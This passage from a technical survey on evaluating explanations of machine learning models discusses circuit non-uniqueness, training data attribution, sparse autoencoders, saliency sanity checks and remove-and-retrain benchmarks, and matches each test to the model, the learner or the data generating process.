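Two researchers can disagree about how a network works even if they know every weight in it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit.

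They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then tried to assign a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in these circuits. They found 45,543 consistent ways to do this, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two logical formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that might carry out the steps. They counted a match as perfect if changing a step in the formula and making the corresponding change in the neurons always had the same effect on the output. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each formula.

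As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decrease levelled off after four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

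The 85 results are compatible, because each shows that a certain part of the network is enough to compute XOR, and several parts can each be enough. They conflict only if a researcher reads each one as *the* way the intact network computes its answer. A Rashomon set is similar, but it contains many good models of one dataset rather than many good explanations of one model. More data would not help choose among the explanations, because the researchers already tested the network on every logical case.

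Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation predicts how the network behaves and helps people control it. If uniqueness does matter, they recommend stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears in larger models.

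In large networks nobody can try every circuit, so researchers estimate how important each connection is. They run the network on an input $x$, replace the signal through one connection $e$ with the signal from an altered input $x'$, and record the change in the output. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the quantity that such methods aim to estimate as

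$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x, x')}\big[\,Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))\,\big]$$

where $M_e(x)$ is the connection's signal on input $x$, and $Y$ is the output given an input and a signal. The network is fixed, but the average depends on a population of inputs and on how the researcher alters them. As in the dispute over marginal and conditional sampling, someone has to choose the replacement values.

They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with one billion parameters on tasks such as completing a sentence with a verb that agrees with its subject. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the inputs and used each one to search for a circuit. They also reworded prompts and changed the search settings. The circuits varied greatly under nearly all of these changes, partly because a connection can matter a great deal for one input and little for another from the same task.

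The last step of the search makes this worse because it keeps only the connections with high averages. Suppose a connection has a true average importance of 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across inputs, and the cutoff is 0.10. If each search uses 1,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.016, so about a quarter of the searches will drop the connection even though the network is the same.

Reporting how often each connection appears would show this uncertainty. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to go further by guaranteeing that the circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset. Such a guarantee would address the variation between samples, but another circuit might be just as stable and explain the behaviour equally well.

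### What the training data did

Some questions about a network are really about how it came to be. Training data attribution asks how a network's outputs would change if its training data had been different, for example without a certain book or photograph. The usual definition of the influence of a training example $z_k$ is

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z_k) = m\big(\theta(D)\big) - m\big(\theta(D \setminus z_k)\big)$$

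where $\theta(D)$ stands for the weights after training on dataset $D$, and $m$ is whatever one wants to measure, such as the error on a test case.

A network's trained weights depend on the random starting weights and the random order of the examples as well as on the dataset, but the formula assumes that the dataset alone determines them. The difference between a network trained with an example and one trained without it may therefore have little to do with the example.

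A variation on the snow gauge example shows how misleading a single comparison can be. Suppose that a network trained on a fixed set of records relies only on the first station with 70% of random seeds and only on the second with the other 30%. Without the records of one unusual winter, the split would be 60 to 40. If the first station has an importance of 2.00 when the network uses it and 0 otherwise, removing that winter lowers its average importance from 1.40 to 1.20. But if one run with the winter is compared with one run without it, the importance falls by 2.00 in 28% of cases, rises by 2.00 in 18%, and stays the same in the rest. About 180 runs of each kind would be needed for the difference in the averages to be twice its standard error.

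In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore define influence as a change in the distribution of networks that training could produce. This distribution is narrower than the learner's distribution $F$ in earlier sections, because the data stay fixed and only the randomness of training varies. One can measure influence by the change in the average, the change in the variance or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other.

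These measures can pick out different examples. In a small regression problem, removing one data point changed the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues identified training images of handwritten digits whose removal would make a network's output less variable, and retraining confirmed the effect. A company that retrains its model every month and wants consistent behaviour might care more about such examples than about those that shift the average.

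This view also changes how to judge influence functions, a common shortcut that avoids retraining. They estimate the effect of removing an example from the curvature of the training loss:

$$\theta(D \setminus z_k) \approx \theta(D) + \frac1N H^{-1} \nabla \ell_k$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and $\nabla \ell_k$ is the gradient of the loss on the removed example. The textbook derivation assumes that there is one best set of weights and that training finds it, which is unrealistic for deep networks. Critics had also found that the estimates were poor predictors of the results of retraining.

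Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that the formula should be expected to predict single runs poorly, because removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution only slightly, while retraining adds a lot of noise. They prove that, under weaker assumptions, applying the formula to a trained network gives approximately a random draw from the networks that training without the example could have produced. In an experiment on the strength of concrete, the formula's predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those of a method that needs more computation because it follows the example's effect through every training step.

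The reply is convincing about the distribution, but it doesn't help everyone who asks about training data. An author who wants to know whether a book caused an output is asking about the network that produced it. One can make that question precise by fixing the seed and the order of the examples and giving the book no weight. The answer is a fact about one training run and may differ for another seed. A developer may have only one run of a very large model, so it is also hard to tell how typical that run is.

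### From a network's features to the world

A scientist may hope that the features inside a network correspond to something in the data generating process. Heap and colleagues made artificial data by mixing known feature directions, with only a few active at a time, and trained sparse autoencoders directly on the mixtures. With enough latents and a suitable penalty on their activity, the autoencoders recovered the original directions almost perfectly.

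Real data can make this impossible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose that snow and frost have perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length one and are always present in the same amount $s$. The activations are then

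$$s\,d_1 + s\,d_2 = \sqrt2\,s \cdot \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The left side needs two latents with a total activity of $2s$. The right side gives the same reconstruction with one latent and an activity of about $1.41s$. An autoencoder penalised for high activity will therefore merge snow and frost into one feature, however much data of this kind it is trained on. To separate them, the scientist needs data from days with one and not the other.

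Researchers who use scientific models usually want to find out what the true features are. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings of neural activity. If a latent in such a model responded whenever an animal saw a certain image, the image might explain the response, but so might anything else that correlated with the image in the recordings, such as the time since the session began. A researcher could distinguish these explanations using recordings from other animals that saw the images in a different order. To find out whether the animal's brain uses the signal, the researcher would have to interfere with the neurons, since changing the latent only shows how the transformer uses it.

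Such experiments would still be needed even if a network got every prediction right because, as Oh and Jin argue, two perfect models can work by different steps. Their argument applies directly to modular addition, where networks with quite different internal patterns all give the correct sum.

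## How the choice of target changes what counts as a test

A test of an explanation compares it with evidence such as the model's output for a changed input, a newly trained model or the result of an experiment. The right comparison depends on the target. Take the claim that the second snow station matters and the first does not. It passes a test on the fitted model, $0.9\,x_2$, because unplugging the first station doesn't change any forecast. It fails a test on new models from the same learning algorithm, because most of them use only the first station. It also fails a test on the river, because the second station adds no information about the river beyond what the first provides.

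### Changing the inputs

An explanation of a fitted model should predict how the model responds when someone changes its inputs. This is easy to check because, as Janzing and colleagues argued, changing an input is an experiment on the program. Watson notes that the model has to be fixed, deterministic and open to queries. The analyst can then see what the model would have output for a different input, whereas a doctor cannot see what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment.

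With images, the analyst usually changes many pixels in order of importance. Sarpong and Commey describe an insertion test that starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should rise quickly. A deletion test instead removes the most important pixels first.

These tests at least query the right model, but they share a problem with marginal sampling, which is that the altered images may look like nothing in the training data. A removal order can also score very well without being meant to describe how the model behaves on ordinary images. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) cites work that found such orders by searching directly for the one that changes the prediction most.

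### Randomising the weights or the labels

Another test is to change the model and check whether the explanation changes too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that a method marks as relevant to a network's output.

The parameter randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and compares the new saliency map with the original after each step. A map that stays the same does not depend on what the network has learned, so it cannot help anyone find the network's faults.

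The data randomisation test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trains a new network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels. The network's accuracy on new images is no better than chance. If a saliency map stays the same when a network is retrained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

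The tests covered a large image classifier and smaller networks that recognise digits or clothing. The table gives the results for some common methods. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, and integrated gradients average this slope along a path from a blank image to the actual one. GradCAM uses slopes at a late layer to highlight regions, and Guided Backprop discards negative values as it traces the slope back through the network.

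| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Changes | Changes and breaks into pieces |
| Integrated gradients | Looks similar, but the signs are scrambled | Signs change, but the object remains visible |
| Guided Backprop | Stays the same | Changes somewhat, but still highlights most of the digit |

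Looking at the saliency maps was a poor way to judge them. Integrated gradients maps still showed a recognisable bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, and its output looked strikingly like some of the maps. A viewer who expects a network to recognise a bird by its outline may mistake an image of that outline for an explanation of what the network does.

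An explanation can pass the label test and still be wrong about the data generating process, because the labels affect the map only through the network. The snow model's explanation, with slopes of 0 and 0.9, passes both tests, because random weights would change the slopes and training on shuffled flows would give slopes near zero. But the explanation ranks the wrong station first as a description of the river.

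### Why a faithful map may fail

Whether a saliency map differs between a trained network and a random one also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. Both networks may respond mainly to the digit, so their maps can agree even if the method works.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct saliency map is known. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images of digits and trained one network to recognise the added shape and another to recognise the digit. Both were 99% accurate. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object for each network, and the maps differed from those of a random network. This one result is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop never depends on the model, but it does not show that the maps are informative on ordinary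 images. The plain gradient also passed, and Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test is too weak to choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that two tests gave conflicting results even though both concern the fitted model. Guided Backprop did poorly when they randomised the weights, but it clearly outperformed the gradient and integrated gradients when they blurred parts of the image and recorded the change in the output.

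They trace part of the conflict to the way researchers compare maps. A popular measure, structural similarity, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a constant that is usually small. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero and they pass the test easily. Gradients are noisy, which helps them pass too.

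The conflict also arises because randomisation can leave part of the network intact. Write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ stands for the layers near the input and $g$ for the layers near the output. If $\phi$ ignores a pixel, the output ignores it whatever weights $g$ has, so a faithful map should give that pixel zero both before and after $g$ is randomised. Binder and colleagues also randomised single layers of a network with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. The network's scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. When randomisation changes the model this little, a faithful map should not change much either.

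Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposed two changes, one that averages out noise and one that avoids the biased similarity measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs it without structural similarity because of Binder and colleagues' criticism.

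The result can still depend on the choice of measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on a medical image classifier, one map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after randomisation, which suggests it had hardly changed. But the tenth of the image it ranked as most important overlapped with the original map's top tenth by only 0.109, about what would be expected by chance.

*GeoXplain* (2026) applies the randomisation test to Aurora, a weather model, and finds that the maps collapse once the whole network is random. It adds that passing "does not by itself establish scientific validity". The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) and Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient. Given the work of Binder and colleagues, it is necessary only if the randomisation changes how the model behaves.

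### Removing features and retraining

Deletion tests confuse lost information with unfamiliar inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to separate the two by retraining. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Giles Hooker who wrote *Please Stop Permuting Features*.) Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, has four steps:

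1. Train a network and use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, and make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each copy, five times, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing random pixels. A steeper fall counts as a better explanation.

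Retraining makes a large difference. The original network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's failure therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance. In the benchmark, gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random removal. Two methods that combine the squares or the variance of many noisy gradients did far better.

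The benchmark tests a new network trained on the remaining pixels, rather than the network that the explanation describes. It measures how much information those pixels hold for the new network, which can use clues that the original ignored. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the benchmark as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model is a different one, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy does not fall, the removed pixels may have been useless, or the remaining pixels may have held the same information.

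In the snow gauge example, suppose one explanation of the fitted model, $0.9\,x_2$, correctly names the second station as the important one, and another wrongly names the first. "Removing" a station means replacing its readings with their average, zero. A higher loss is better in the tests that remove the named station, while a lower loss is better in the table's two tests that keep it and remove the other.

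| Test | Loss if the explanation names the second station (true of the model) | Loss if it names the first (false of the model) | Explanation with the better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the named station, same model | 1.25 | 0.44 | True |
| Remove the named station, retrain | 0.25 | 0.44 | False |
| Keep only the named station, retrain | 0.44 | 0.25 | False |
| Keep only the named station, refit only the last step | 0.44 | 1.25 | True |

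As with leave-one-covariate-out importance, a new model predicts better without the second station than without the first, so the true explanation gets the worse score. Both tests that retrain from scratch rank the first station higher because it is more informative about the river, and that ranking is correct as a description of the data.

Cai and colleagues call this mismatch a general flaw in the benchmark, because a trained model may not use all the relevant features. They also point out that removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves those with negative scores in place. A feature shared by two classes may count against one of them in the original network, yet help a new network recognise that class once more informative features are gone. When they ranked pixels by the absolute value of their integrated gradients scores, removing the top 90% gave an accuracy 6% lower than removing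 90% at random. Hooker and colleagues had likewise found that squaring the scores made the simple methods slightly better than chance.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the most important features and remove the rest. As the third row of the table shows, this doesn't help if the new model can switch to a better feature. Their fastest version, which keeps the inner layers of the original network and retrains only the last one, does help in the snow example. In the fourth row, the model's first step still reads only the second station, so an explanation that picks the first station still fails after the final coefficient is refitted. Retraining less of the model makes the test more about the original model. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping features, with full retraining, and found that it hardly distinguished between methods.

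New networks can also learn from the gaps, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. If a method blanks out a bird-shaped region in every picture of a bird, a new network can recognise the hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant called ROAD that fills the gaps with noisy estimates to hide where they are.

That does not remove another bias, which *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) demonstrated by blurring saliency maps. Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, because the procedure doesn't use the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Removing pixels according to a blurred map takes out connected regions, whereas a speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels that contain much the same information. With bird photographs, removing half the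 pixels at random left an accuracy of 71%, while removing a random rectangle of the same area left 28%, although neither choice of pixels depended on the network.

Song and colleagues also give an extreme example with two coin tosses, in which the label is the result of the first coin. An explanation method identifies whichever coin the model relies on. Replacing that method with a rule that always selects the first coin, regardless of the model, improves the ROAR score.

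To test a claim about the learner, the analyst should retrain it and explain the new models, not just measure their accuracy. For example, to test whether the procedure usually relies on the first station, the analyst can train it on fresh samples and count how many of the resulting models rely on that station. Refits that share data make the result look more certain than it is, as the coverage simulations showed. Removing a feature and retraining measures only how well the learner can do without that feature.

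### Simulations, fresh samples and experiments

Retraining cannot reveal a learner's bias, but a simulation can, because the analyst wrote the equation that generated the data. In *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues used 12 equations, some smooth and some with jumps. For each equation, they tuned boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, then trained each learner on ten fresh datasets of 50,000 or 500,000 cases. They compared the partial dependence curves with the true ones and divided the error into bias and variance.

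All three learners produced biased curves even when the features were independent. The networks were less biased for smooth equations, the boosted trees followed jumps better, and the forests did worst. The tree-based methods flattened the curves at the extremes of a feature's range. More data reduced the bias, but the bias remained a concern. Someone with one real dataset of this size could get a narrow interval around a curve of the wrong shape and have no way to tell.

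A simulation shows whether a method can recover the truth in a process like the simulated one, but not whether the real process is like that. Using real features with an artificial outcome, as in the simulated gene study, makes the correlations among the features realistic, but not the relation between the features and the outcome.

Simulated truth is also a poor standard for an explanation of the fitted model, unless the model has learned the intended rule. Suppose the simulated river follows the first station, but the fitted model is $0.9\,x_2$. An explanation that names the second station would count as an error, although the mistake is in the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* therefore recommends reporting the model's accuracy. High accuracy is convincing evidence that the model has learned the intended rule in a task like the added shapes, which a network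 cannot solve by looking at the digit. It is much weaker evidence when features are correlated, because several different rules can then predict well.

Repeating a study on a fresh sample shows whether a finding was due to chance in the first sample. But the same learner may repeat a mistake on both samples. The snow learner, for example, understates the first station's importance on average. Watson borrows a standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, that passing a test supports a claim only if the test was very likely to expose the claim's flaws. By that standard, a replication with the same learner is a severe test of a claim about the learner, but only a mild test of a claim about the river. Using a different kind of learner makes the test of the claim about the river more severe, since the two learners may not share a bias.

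Testing a claim about what would happen if someone changed a feature calls for an experiment in the world. Assigning a treatment at random breaks its connection with everything else that affects the outcome, including causes that nobody recorded. Watson notes that the result is the average effect across the people in the trial, not the effect on any one of them.

Such an experiment cannot refute a claim about associations. Shovelling away the snow at the second station would show that the snow there does not feed the river, but it would not show that the station's reading predicts the flow poorly.

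### Agreement with experts

People often judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners from industry and science chose between explanation methods mainly by superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched their intuition.

Comparing an explanation with an expert's judgment tests the model and the explanation together. Suppose a doctor expects a symptom to matter and the explanation marks it as important. The model may have learned to use the symptom, and the explanation may be correct. But the model may also ignore the symptom, and the explanation may mark it as important only because it is correlated with another feature. If the doctor disagrees with the explanation, the model, the explanation or the doctor may be wrong.

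The pneumonia model in Zhao and Hastie's example gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, which surprised the researchers who built it. The explanation described the model correctly, and the model's prediction matched the hospital's records. Anyone who had rejected the explanation as implausible would have missed the reason not to use the model to decide who needs care. With the edge detector, a viewer could easily make the opposite mistake and accept its output as an explanation, because it highlights just what the viewer expects even though it doesn't explain any model.

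Burk and colleagues also match statistical tests to targets, but they accept the learner's tests as tests of the data generating process, which leaves the learner's bias unchecked. The table matches the other tests to targets as well and separates associations from causes.

| Target | Question | Source of uncertainty | Fitting test | Misleading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | How does this model respond to its inputs? | Limited test cases and random replacements | Change the inputs and compare the output with what the explanation predicts | Remove a feature and retrain from scratch |
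| Learner | What do models trained this way tend to rely on? | Also the training sample and the random seed | Retrain on fresh samples and explain each new model | Add test cases for one fitted model |
| Data generating process: associations | Which features carry information about the outcome? | Also the learner's bias | Simulate similar data with a known truth, then replicate on fresh samples with different learners | Randomise the model's weights |
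| Data generating process: causes | What would happen if someone changed the feature? | Also unrecorded common causes | Change the feature in an experiment | Change the number entered into the program |
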